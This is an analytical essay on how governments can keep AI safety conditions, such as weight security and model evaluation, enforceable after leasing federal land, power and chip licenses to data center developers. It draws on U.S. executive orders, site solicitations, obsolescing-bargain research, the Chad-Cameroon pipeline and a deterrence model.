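# The obsolescing bargain problem: keeping AI safety conditions enforceable after land, power and chip licenses are granted

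## Safety conditions on public land, power and chips

Companies that train the most capable AI models need very large amounts of land, electricity and specialized chips. Governments control part of the access to all three, because public agencies own land, own or regulate electric utilities, and license chip exports. An agency can therefore attach conditions to what it grants. For example, it can provide a site only if the company guards its models against theft or lets public experts test them for dangerous abilities. Once the data center is built and the chips are running, however, the agency may have nothing left to withhold, or nothing it would dare to withhold, and the company can stop keeping its promises.

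The term "obsolescing bargain" comes from research on foreign investment, where Raymond Vernon claimed that a deal between a foreign investor and a host government shifts in the government's favor once the investor has sunk its money. The worry about AI is the reverse, that the public side loses leverage once it has granted land, power or chip licenses. This problem is best called fading grantor leverage.

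### What a data center needs, and who supplies it

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that a single training cluster could need up to 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants and about fifty times what the largest clusters drew at the time. Electricity still costs little compared with the hardware. For a data center built around Nvidia's H100, a chip since overtaken, IFP gives a capital cost of about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Power adds roughly $560 a year, about 5% of the annual capital cost.

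A government has more leverage over AI companies through the supply of electricity than through its price. Doubling the price would raise the yearly cost of a chip by about 5%, which a company could absorb. Cutting the supply would idle equipment that costs about $31 per chip per day whether it runs or not, or some $3 million a day at a site with 100,000 chips. Companies lack a fast connection to a large and steady supply. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and IFP regards quicker access to energy as the most valuable thing the US government can offer them.

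Such a project involves several parties. The grantor is the public body that gives the land, power or license and sets the conditions. The site owner holds the ground lease and puts up the building. "Developer" here means the AI company that trains or runs models inside it, although leasing documents often use the word for the company that constructs the building. A utility delivers the electricity, and a chip seller such as Nvidia supplies the processors. For data centers in many foreign countries, the seller also needs an export license from the US government, which makes the licensing agency a grantor too.

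The site owner and the developer are often different companies. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, Carlyle, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, won a competition for land at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Neither is an AI developer. They would finance, build and operate the facilities, and presumably rent space to companies that run AI models.

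Land and power can also come from different providers. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but covers only the land. The site owner has to reach a separate agreement with the electric utility. The Tennessee Valley Authority provides the power, and the city distributes it. An agency that wrote a safety condition into the lease there would not be able to enforce it by cutting off the power.

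### What a government might ask in return

A safety obligation is a commitment about the developer's conduct that is attached to a public benefit. The most familiar is to secure a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, because anyone who copies them has the model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Other obligations are to give a public body the access it needs to test a model for dangerous capabilities, to report on matters such as investors or planned training runs, and to protect the chips physically.

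IFP argues for giving faster permits and help with financing only to companies that meet a security standard. Developers race one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. The public would bear much of the damage from a theft, so no single company has reason to pay to prevent it. Tying the benefits to the standard would remove the competitive disadvantage of spending on security.

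The argument holds as long as the benefit to the company outweighs the burden of the condition. IFP itself objects to a rule that federal sites run on clean power because it puts companies building in the United States at a disadvantage, and it notes that Gulf states are courting the same companies with cheap energy and state capital. A heavy safety obligation could drive them away too. Before construction the company can still back out, so the grantor has to set conditions that the company will accept.

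### Executive Order 14141

The clearest American attempt at such a trade is Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites to lease for "frontier AI data centers". The order defined these as data centers that could be used to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. Construction was to begin by January 1, 2026, and the data centers were to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

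Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's client alert, separates what applicants had to submit, what the agencies had to weigh and what the leases had to contain. The breakdown of safety provisions below uses these categories and further divides the lease terms into those a company could meet by signing and those it would have to keep meeting.

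| Stage | Safety provision in section 4 | Sanction named there |
|---|---|---|
| Application, 4(e) | Plans for the frontier training work and for lab security, including who and what may enter | None, though a weak plan could lose the bid |
| Selection, 4(g) | Agencies consider proposed safety and security measures, among sixteen criteria | None, same remark |
| Signing, 4(h)(v) | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute to facilitate research and evaluations on models | None |
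| Operation, 4(h)(iv) | Adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, covering model weights | None |
| Operation, 4(h)(vi) | Reports on investors; limits on investors the agencies reject on security grounds | None |
| Operation, 4(h)(vii) | Collaboration on recurring assessments of what the models mean for national security | None |
| Operation, 4(i) | Hardware-security regulations, reviewed at least yearly | "Appropriate penalties" |

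The agencies had the most bargaining power at the first stage in the table, when several bidders were competing and none had committed to a site. But plans and criteria are promises, and nothing in 4(e) or 4(g) made a winner's security plan binding, so the agencies would have had to copy it into the lease.

The memorandum requirement in 4(h)(v) is weaker than it looks. The lease had to make the company sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the government's model-testing body, which had no power to punish anyone. The memorandum's purpose was to "facilitate" collaborative evaluations, so a company that signed it and then gave the testers slow or limited access might well have met the letter of its lease.

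The security standards in 4(h)(iv) were easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a company follows a named standard. But methods of attack change over the life of a building, and a lease signed in 2025 would keep up only if it had a reopener clause, which lets the grantor revise conditions later. Biden's order provided something similar only in 4(i), which relied on regulations that an agency can amend without the tenant's consent. It required the Defense Department to issue regulations for computing hardware on its sites, review them every year and revise them where necessary. The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

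If a company on one of these sites had turned the evaluators away in its third year, the penalty would have depended on its lease. Section 4 sets penalties only for violating the hardware rules, and the order left the two secretaries to decide whether to include fines, suspension or termination in the leases. Without such clauses, the government would probably have had an ordinary claim for breach of contract, which is a poor remedy because nobody can say what a missed evaluation costs in dollars. Termination would be too harsh, because it would close a multibillion-dollar facility over a dispute about access.

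The order allowed a data center's owner and operator to be different parties, and it placed most of these duties on "non-Federal parties", defined as private entities with a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. A developer that only rented computing space from the site owner would have had no such contract, so those duties would not have bound it directly. The site owner would have had to pass them on in the rental agreement, and the government would have had to enforce them through a landlord with a commercial reason to keep its tenant happy. The evaluation duty also covered only models developed, run or stored at the site or in the course of work there, so it did not apply to a model that the same developer trained and ran on private land.

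IFP judged the order's security terms too weak to protect the most important models from theft. That criticism is about how strict the order was, and stricter standards would still have left the gaps over remedies and parties.

### What replaced it

These terms were never tested, because President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the Energy Department had asked for any bids. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, describes the September 2025 request for the Idaho National Laboratory as the first of several. The one-sentence revocation is section 4 of Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says Biden's order was revoked because it would have burdened data centers on federal land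 with diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms.

The new order kept the offer of federal land and added loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental review. It does not require anyone to evaluate models or protect their weights. The Defense Department's leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations", which concern military bases more than AI.

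An executive order need not list every condition, so the agencies could still have restored some in their solicitations. The law firm Perkins Coie lists four solicitations that the Energy Department issued in the autumn of 2025, for sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky. The most informative, for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, requires bidders to submit a security plan against cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department reviews security throughout the lease, may demand further measures, and may end the lease if a serious risk remains. A parallel review covers foreign influence and requires updated disclosures within fifteen business days of a change in ownership or control.

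This is a continuing obligation, and in one respect it is firmer than Biden's section 4(h), because the solicitation specifies termination as the sanction. A security plan could cover model weights if the department insisted. But the general lease requirements, the instructions to bidders and the list of possible mandatory clauses contain no duty specifically to protect weights or to let anyone evaluate a model. The possible clauses do cover kickbacks, wages, wildlife and land restoration. In ranking bids, the department gives the most weight to the government's return and the bidder's finances, and puts the project plan, which contains the security plan, in the lowest tier. The final lease at Oak Ridge could still include a safety obligation, since the department has left reporting duties to be set there.

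The military offers are harder to judge from outside because the notices only summarize the terms. The Department of the Air Force is offering land on five bases and seeks at least market-value rent and first refusal on any power generated on site. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* adds that the facilities will mainly serve commercial customers. In November 2026 the Army opened nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that each leased site must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days, and that projects should avoid drawing on aquifers. The Army therefore does attach demanding operating conditions to its land, but the reported ones concern electricity and water. Some leases may still be open to new terms, because when the Army chose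 Carlyle and CyrusOne in March 2026 it had only agreed to negotiate with them, according to EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026).

### Leverage before and after construction

Suppose a state agency owns a plot beside a substation and offers it to a data center company, on the condition that inspectors may check the security of the AI models there every year. Either side can walk away before signing. After signing, the company spends $2 billion on foundations, halls and cabling. That money is a sunk cost, because the company can't move what it built or sell it for anything near what it paid. In the fifth year, the company refuses to let the inspectors in.

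Leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off for breaking its word, at a loss one is willing to bear. If a public agency transfers a plot of land to a company outright, the land is a one-off grant, because the company needs no further decision from the agency to keep it. The agency has a continuing lever if it also supplies the electricity under a contract that lets it reduce the supply or change its price. The money the company has sunk into its building strengthens that lever, since the company cannot move the building elsewhere, but it doesn't help an agency that has no lever left.

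Much of what governments now offer is a one-off benefit. A faster permit is almost purely one-off, because nobody can take back the two years it saved. A lease is harder to classify. It runs for decades, but the government may be able to withhold the land only by ending the lease, and the company may not believe that threat.

At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department expects one to two years of construction and ten or more of operation, so nearly all of a safety obligation's term would come after the bargaining is over. Holding a developer to its commitments during those years would depend on which benefits the grantor can still withhold, whether it would withhold them, and which obligations are specific enough for anyone to notice a breach.

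## Who gains leverage once a project is built

Who gains leverage depends on what each side has handed over by the time construction ends. In the best-known account, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon concluded that host governments gain the stronger bargaining position once mines and oil fields are built. A similar shift at a data center would help an agency enforce safety conditions. But in other cases, the side that set the conditions lost its leverage.

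### Vernon's argument

Vernon had natural resources in mind. Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* describes a version of the bargain with several stages, which a copper mine illustrates well.

Before it invests, a mining company has the stronger position because it could dig in another country and has skills and equipment that the host government lacks. The government therefore offers generous terms. The company then spends its money on shafts, roads and a smelter, none of which it can take with it if it leaves. From then on, the government can use those assets as leverage.

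Two slower changes add to the shift. The government often comes to think it made a poor deal, especially if the mine earns more than anyone expected and the company sends the profits home. Local firms also learn the trade, and the country may eventually be able to run the mine without the foreign company. The government then asks for more, from higher taxes to ownership of the mine. In his last book (1998), Vernon summed up the host government's attitude at this stage as "What have you done for me lately?" (Eden, *The realist adjusts the sails*, 2000).

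So in Vernon's theory construction strengthens the government, which is the opposite of fading grantor leverage.

In his argument, sunk money makes it expensive for the company to leave, and local learning lets the government manage if the company leaves anyway. Without that learning, a government could still make threats, but carrying them out might leave it with a flooded mine. Similarly, a government that took over an AI data center would get a building full of chips without the staff who know how to train models on them.

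### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk costs to demand better terms after the deal. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a company expects a building to earn $2.6 billion over its life, after running costs and in today's money, and construction costs $2 billion. The profit is $600 million, compared with $500 million at the next-best site.

Before construction, a government whose demands cost the company more than $100 million loses the project to the other site. After construction, the company has already spent the $2 billion, whether it stays or leaves. If it could sell what it built for $300 million, it would accept demands costing up to $2.3 billion rather than leave. The most the government can demand has grown by a factor of 23, although nothing about the building or the market has changed.

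That figure is the most a government can extract, and only a government that can stop the building from earning money can come close to it. A government with no say over the site after it opens can extract nothing, however much the company has sunk into it.

Companies also anticipate hold-up. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, reports that the fear of governments changing the rules after a company has invested can add 2 to 6 percentage points to its cost of capital, depending on the country and sector. An increase of 5 points lowers what a company will pay for an infrastructure contract by 35%, or requires it to charge users 20% more. A government that keeps wide powers to revise a deal can therefore expect lower bids or higher charges for users, and the same would presumably be true of an agency that insisted on open-ended safety conditions.

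Companies can also use this kind of leverage against governments. A firm that has taken over a city's water supply can insist on better terms, because the city has already run its tender and can't go without water while it looks for another company. Guasch calls this hold-up too. The government has usually sunk little capital of its own in these cases, but it is exposed because replacing the company would be slow and unpleasant.

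### Which side loses leverage

Both directions follow from how Eden and colleagues define bargaining power, which is the ability to withhold something the other side wants. The amount of power depends on how badly the other side wants it and what it could get elsewhere. Before a deal, each side can withhold everything it is offering. A side loses leverage once it has delivered what the other needed and cannot take it back.

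By the time a mine produces its first ore, the company has delivered nearly everything. The government has given permission to dig, but it can still tax the ore, hold it at the port or cancel the license, so leverage moves toward the government.

Suppose a state pays a company $200 million to open a factory, and the company promises 3,000 jobs for ten years. A year after opening, the state has paid in full, but the company has delivered only a tenth of what it promised. The company has sunk costs too, but they give the state little leverage because the state's ordinary taxes and permits apply to every factory and can't easily be turned against one. Leverage therefore moves toward the company, and the state would have kept more of it by paying in installments or reserving a right to recover the money.

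When a data center is built, the site owner has put up the building, and the public side may have given land, a fast permit and a tax break. A public body that can still reduce the site's electricity is in much the same position as the government at the mine, while one that had only the permit and the tax break to give is closer to the state that paid for the factory.

Leverage also depends on what the government asked for. In Vernon's account, the government wanted a mine and had one on opening day. Safety obligations, by contrast, take many years to fulfill. When the data center opens, the developer has fulfilled almost none of them and can still withhold the rest, but the government has already granted the land, power and chip licenses.

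When a developer rents its data center, the site owner has invested in the building, but the developer has to keep the safety commitment. If the site closes, a developer that can move its work to another data center when its rental contract ends loses much less than the owner does. The owner may therefore be the company most exposed to hold-up, even if it has never trained a model.

### How Vernon's prediction held up

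Governments nationalized many foreign mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, which seemed to support Vernon's argument. But some companies protected themselves better than others. When Chile took over the American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda got nothing. Eden and colleagues report that Theodore Moran, who studied the industry, attributed this difference to the alliances Kennecott had built inside Chile and abroad.

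The theory predicted outcomes less well outside mining. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries, measuring bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owned. By that measure, according to a summary by Eden and colleagues, bargains did not shift toward governments, particularly in high-technology industries. The usual explanation is that factories are smaller and easier to move than mines, and their technology is harder for local firms to copy. Host countries also have a reason to satisfy a company that keeps bringing in new technology.

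Kobrin's test measured only ownership, though, so it would not have detected a government raising taxes or imposing new rules of conduct without taking shares. His result is better evidence that governments rarely took over high-technology factories than that they had no influence over them.

Frontier AI has features of both industries. The building is as immobile as a mine, but the developer's know-how changes quickly and few others have it. Sushil Vachani's study of foreign subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 suggests that such know-how matters a lot. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their terms over the long run. The finding about size seems to conflict with the usual explanation, which holds that small investments are safer. If these findings carry over to AI, the largest and most advanced developers would be the hardest to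 hold to a condition.

The Mexican car industry, which Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied in 1979, is the case most like a grantor gradually losing leverage. The Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter, because it controlled access to a market they needed. Once inside, they built close ties with local suppliers and distributors, and their bargaining power grew. Mexico could hardly punish a carmaker without also hurting these local firms, and the prospect of more technology gave the government another reason to hold back.

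A domestic AI developer could become entrenched in a similar way if public agencies and other businesses came to depend on its models. The surrounding area would probably depend less on a data center than on a car plant, because a finished data center employs few people. The comparison also fits a developer with one dominant government customer better than one whose customers could switch to a rival's model within weeks.

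Companies can also draw power from investments they have not yet made, as Canada found with its National Energy Program. Foreign oil companies had sunk so much capital there that, under Vernon's theory, they should have given way. Instead they defeated the program by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and canceling new investments. Governments that hope to attract a developer's next data center face the same difficulty when they enforce conditions at its current one. An American developer has no foreign government to call on against Washington, though it may find allies in Congress or in the state where it builds.

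A second wave of investors can reopen a settled bargain. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, follow the Canadian car industry, where Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had long been treated as domestic firms by the time Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants in the 1980s. The government could now bargain with the newcomers too, but its commitments to the older firms limited what it could do, and those firms used their position to press for favorable treatment. An agency that gave its first few AI tenants easy terms might have similar trouble asking more of the next ones.

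By the early 2000s, many scholars thought Vernon's theory was out of date. Countries were competing for foreign investment and seldom screened it. Wint (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced*, cites a United Nations count in which 95% of the changes to national investment rules between 1991 and 2002 made them more liberal. Eden and colleagues proposed keeping the useful parts of the theory in what they call the political bargaining model, in which companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, often for a whole industry at once. The outcome of each round depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, and the shift that Vernon described is one special case.

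This makes the model harder to refute than Vernon's, because almost any outcome fits some mix of goals, resources and constraints. But it highlights a possibility that a narrow reading of a lease would miss. A developer that dislikes a safety obligation can lobby to have the rule changed for everyone instead of breaking it, and it will have many chances to do so over a ten-year lease.

Investment treaties are among the constraints that Eden and colleagues add. In these treaties, two countries promise each other's investors certain protections, such as treatment no worse than the host gives its own companies. The treaties make it riskier for a government to break a deal. According to Eden, Vernon considered them fragile and easy to breach.

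An American developer building on American land could not use such a treaty against its own government and would have to rely on its lease and the courts. But a lease firm enough to stop the government from doubling the rent in the fifth year may also stop it from updating a safety condition, such as a security standard. A reopener clause could allow such updates, but both sides would have to accept it at the start, while the company can still go elsewhere.

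### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

The World Bank lost much of its leverage over an oil project in Chad after the pipeline was built. Chad has no coast, and a group of oil companies led by Exxon needed more than 1,000 kilometers of pipe through Cameroon to export its oil. Exxon refused to go ahead without the Bank, as Gould and Winters explain in *Petroleum blues* (2012). The companies wanted protection against expropriation and a way to deflect campaigners' criticism. The Bank and its affiliates put up only about 9% of the expected $3.7 billion cost, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), but they could hold up the whole project by refusing to take part.

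In return for its support, the Bank wanted Chad to spend the oil money on reducing poverty. Chad's parliament passed a law for this purpose in 1999. Royalties and dividends went into an escrow account in London, which the Bank could freeze. The law reserved 10% of this money for future generations and most of the rest for health, education and other priority sectors. A committee with members from outside the government had to approve the spending, but it could not enforce its decisions.

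Once the pipeline was built, the Bank could no longer use its approval as leverage, but it still had leverage through the account because new money kept flowing in. But taxes on the oil bypassed the account and went straight to the government, and the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a while at the government's request.

Oil began to flow in 2003, ahead of schedule, and prices rose. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. In December 2005 Chad rewrote the law without the Bank's consent, abolishing the fund for future generations and adding security to the priority sectors. A week later the Bank froze the account and suspended payments on all its loans to the country. In April 2006 Chad's oil minister threatened to stop the oil within three days unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the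 oil companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. Chad and the Bank settled before the end of the month.

Gould and Winters regard the settlement as a capitulation, because Chad no longer had to save any of its oil revenue and could spend more of it on soldiers and police. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group notes that Chad also promised to spend 70% of its entire budget on priority sectors, which was stricter on paper than the old rule, since that had covered only part of the oil revenue. In 2007, however, Chad spent about 58% on those sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply. Chad repaid its remaining $65.7 million of loans for the program in September 2008, and the Bank gave up its role in managing the oil money. The evaluators write that the Bank asked for the repayment, while the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, reports that Chad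 offered it.

Gould and Winters had already analyzed the dispute in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (2007), which combines Vernon's theory with a bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Each round of delay multiplies the deal's value by a factor *a* for the side that makes the first offer and *b* for the other, with a factor nearer 1 meaning more patience. The first side's share is then (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*). A modest change in patience can shift a large part of the gains. If both factors are 0.9, the first side gets about 53%, but if the other side's factor rises to 0.95, the first side's share falls to about 34%.

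Before construction, delay hurt Chad, which had little income and could not export its oil without a pipeline. Once it was earning far more from oil than it received in foreign aid, it had less reason to fear the Bank. The freeze still hurt, because Chad was short of money for its army and civil service, and rebels attacked the capital that April. But Chad's threat to stop the oil meant that delay would also hurt others. American companies held 65% of the project, and Gould and Winters think pressure from the United States and France explains why the Bank backed down.

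Chad also gained leverage over the project's investors, which is the shift Vernon described. After its success against the Bank, the government renegotiated taxes with two of the oil companies, Chevron and Petronas, and got an additional $450 million. The companies had already sunk their money into the project and knew that Chinese firms would gladly replace them. The government gained this leverage and escaped the Bank's conditions within the same year, in both cases because the other side had already delivered its part of the deal.

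The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group blames the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment to the program, and doubts that any other design would have worked without it. This doesn't really conflict with the leverage explanation, since a government that wants to spend the money as agreed needs no one to force it. The group also thinks the oil companies would have built the pipeline without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later. If so, the Bank had less leverage from the start than it seemed to. The group does credit the Bank with getting more money to the priority sectors than they would otherwise have received, so the Bank's conditions had some effect even as they weakened.

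Chad resembles a domestic AI developer in that it had already received the benefit when it broke the conditions, and it could threaten to interrupt something that powerful governments wanted. But Chad was a sovereign state with an army, and it could change the law that bound it. A developer can only lobby for changes to the law, and a court can order it to pay damages. The case therefore probably overstates how easily a company could escape its conditions. However, the Bank could freeze much of Chad's oil income, and none of the federal land offers described so far gives an agency anything close to that control over a developer's revenue.

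### Renegotiated concessions in Latin America

Guasch collected data on far more deals, and most of the recipients were companies. His data cover more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession gives a private operator the right to run a road, a water system or another public service for a limited time and to collect the revenue. In return, the operator usually promises to invest. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated only if the parties changed it substantially in a way the contract had not provided for, so routine price reviews don't count.

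| | All concessions | Transport | Water and sanitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share renegotiated | 30% | 54.7% | 74.4% |
| Average time from award | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Operator asked | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| Government asked | 26% | 27% | 24% |
| Both asked | 13% | 16% | 10% |

The overall rate is low because it includes telecommunications, where governments mostly sold the companies outright. Without that sector, the rate is 41.5%. These contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but 85% of the renegotiations came within four years of the award.

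Operators asked for new terms more than twice as often as governments did, and they usually got better ones. In 69% of the renegotiated contracts the operator got more time to make its promised investments, and in 62% it was allowed to invest less. Prices rose in 62% and fell in 19%. In general, the operators kept their concessions but delivered less than they had promised, or delivered it later.

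Not all of this was opportunism. Operators that had borrowed in dollars but collected revenue in local currency could get into real trouble through no fault of their own when Mexico devalued its currency sharply in 1994 and Brazil did so in 1999. Some of the governments' requests came from operators' failure to comply, and others from the election calendar. The figures record who asked and what changed, but not who was in the right, which limits them as evidence.

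The differences in renegotiation rates between sectors fit the rule about leverage. Only 9.7% of electricity concessions were renegotiated. Guasch attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications partly to competition, because a government that could turn to another supplier had less to fear from an operator's threat to walk away. Governments seldom have that option with water, because few cities have a second water company.

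A domestic AI developer falls between the two. Most data centers on public land would serve commercial customers, and no town loses its water if one shuts down, so the agency can bear a dispute better than a mayor could. Other developers may also be willing to rent the space. But if the government wants a particular company's models tested, replacing that company at the site defeats the purpose, because the company can keep training them elsewhere. The concession data also come from countries where regulation of private operators was new, and an American agency may be better at holding a company to a contract.

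In Latin America, 17% of concessions were renegotiated where a regulatory agency existed, against 61% where there was none. This is a raw comparison, and the countries and sectors with regulators may have differed in other ways. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* also finds that having a regulator in place at the time of the award matters. It covers 307 water and transport projects in five countries and focuses on renegotiations that governments started. For safety obligations, this would mean that a body with the staff and authority to check compliance exists before the lease is signed.

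Outside telecommunications, 46% of the contracts that governments awarded by competitive bidding were later renegotiated, compared with 8% of those they negotiated with a single company. Guasch thinks that operators in direct talks got such good terms at the outset that they had less reason to seek better ones later. He also warns that if bidders expect to renegotiate, an auction may pick the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the one best at the job. The Energy Department chooses tenants for its AI sites by competition and asks each bidder for a security plan. A bidder that expected the department to relax the plan after construction could promise more than one that intended to carry it out.

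## When a developer has reason to keep complying

If a bidder promises a strict security plan but intends to drop it after construction, it must expect to lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. A simple model shows when that expectation is correct.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer cares only about money. It will honor a safety obligation in a given year if

*p* × *q* × *L* ≥ *c*

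Here *c* is the yearly cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the grantor detects a breach, *q* is the chance that it imposes the sanction after detecting one, and *L* is what the developer loses if sanctioned. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

The rule comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and resources on something else. Most later work uses a single probability of punishment. Here it makes sense to split that into the probability of being caught and the probability of being punished once caught, because an agency that catches an AI developer breaking its lease may well decide to do nothing.

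Since only the product of the fine and the chance of paying it matters, a 10% chance of losing $1 billion can deter as well as a 50% chance of losing $200 million. Becker concluded that an authority should set the highest possible fine and save money on catching people (Polinsky and Shavell 2008, *law, public enforcement of*). For data centers, this would suggest one enormous sanction, such as losing the site, that the government would hardly ever have to use.

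But Becker reaches his conclusion by treating a fine as a transfer of money that does no damage to society. Closing a data center does a lot of damage, some of it to the government that closes it. So a larger *L* tends to bring a smaller *q*, and their product may not rise.

The expected penalty can fall to almost nothing for three reasons. If the grantor has nothing left to withhold, *L* is near zero. This is fading grantor leverage in the strict sense, because the grantor had leverage before the deal and gave it away. If the sanction would hurt the grantor too much, *q* is near zero, even though the grantor could still impose it. Construction may even have raised *L*, as Vernon's theory predicts, while also giving the grantor more to lose. If breaches go undetected, *p* is near zero, which may have been true since both sides signed.

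These failures need different remedies. Hiring inspectors doesn't help an agency that has sold its land, and a tougher termination clause is no use if the agency can't see inside the building.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Complying costs the developer $100 million a year, and the agency has a 50% chance of detecting a breach. The table compares a sale of land, a lease the agency can terminate, and a performance bond (money the developer posts in advance and forfeits if it breaks its commitments).

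| Arrangement | *L* | *q* | Expected penalty | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land sold outright | $0 | Any | $0 | No |
| Lease the agency can terminate | $20 billion | 0.5% | $50 million | No |
| Performance bond | $400 million | 80% | $160 million | Yes |

The lease threatens a loss fifty times as large as the bond does, and it deters less.

No change in *p* or *q* would give the developer a reason to comply under the land sale, but the result for the lease is much less certain. If the developer thought the chance of termination was 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected penalty would be $100 million and it would comply. At 2%, the lease would work better than the bond. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within half a percentage point, so an agency that relies on termination can't be sure the sanction works.

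The bond leaves more room for error. With the other figures unchanged, it gives the developer reason to keep complying as long as *q* is at least 50%, or *p* is at least about 31%. It no longer does so if the agency accepts a bond of less than $250 million or if compliance costs more than $160 million a year.

These sums assume that the developer bears the loss. If the developer rents from a site owner and can move its work elsewhere for $2 billion, the threat to terminate the lease is worth only $5 million a year to it. A bond that the site owner posts may not affect the developer unless the rental agreement passes the loss on to it.

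### Detecting a breach

For an ordinary fine, detection is often the weak point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar inequality for India's data protection law. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while breaking the rules risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth another 1 billion. If the combined chance of a breach, its detection and a sanction is 15%, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. A combined chance of about 3% would be enough to make the expected loss equal the cost of complying, so *Data Governance* concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

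That conclusion depends on the regulator being willing to collect the penalty. With a lease, where the agency hesitates to act, even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty in the example to only $100 million, which is just enough.

The developer also has some control over *p*. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a company that sells an AI system and chooses how easy the system is to audit. Both that choice and the customer's monitoring affect the chance that evidence of a failure turns up. A developer that expects inspections could likewise keep poor records or route sensitive work through another site. It has less control over outside sources of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that China, the European Union and the United States have called for or begun measures such as safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and incident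 reporting. An employee who can safely report a missed security check may help an agency more than another annual visit would.

An agency could avoid inspections by waiting for harm, such as the theft of a model, and punishing the developer then. Polinsky and Shavell point out that penalties for harm have to be larger than penalties for risky conduct, because most risky conduct doesn't end in harm. Suppose that skipping the precautions adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a theft. Even if the agency discovered every theft and always acted, it would need a sanction of $10 billion to outweigh a $100 million saving. A $250 million bond would have the same effect if the agency checked the precautions and had the detection and enforcement rates in the example.

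Deterrence weakens when the agency misses violations, and also when it takes the bond from a developer that has complied. In the example, breaking the rules has an expected penalty of $160 million. If a compliant developer faced a 15% chance each year of losing its $400 million bond anyway, it would expect to lose $60 million, and the $100 million difference would only just cover the cost of compliance. Vague obligations make such mistakes more likely. Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a developer had "facilitated" an evaluation, but they would probably agree about whether it had handed over a model by a certain date.

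### Threats the grantor would carry out

So far *q* has been a number without an explanation. The grantor makes its own calculation after it finds a breach, and it acts only if

*G* + *R* > *D*

where *G* is what it gains directly from the sanction, *R* is the value of being known to later applicants as an agency that enforces its terms, and *D* is its own loss. The developer doesn't know these amounts exactly, so *q* is its estimate of the chance that the inequality will hold when the time comes.

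To continue with invented numbers, suppose that terminating the lease would cost the government $2 billion in lost rent, lawsuits and disruption to services it buys from the developer, and that restoring security at one site is worth $150 million to the government. It would then terminate only if the reputation it gained with future tenants were worth more than $1.85 billion. Taking the bond might cost $30 million in legal fees, and the agency would receive $400 million.

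Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, models a government's decision to expropriate in much the same way. The government seizes a factory if the revenue from running it, plus the political benefits, exceeds the political costs plus the taxes it would otherwise collect, so it is more likely to seize a factory that pays little tax. Similarly, an agency that earns a high rent from a data center on public land should have more to lose by closing it. The Energy Department's emphasis on financial return at Oak Ridge may therefore weaken the threat of closure behind its security terms.

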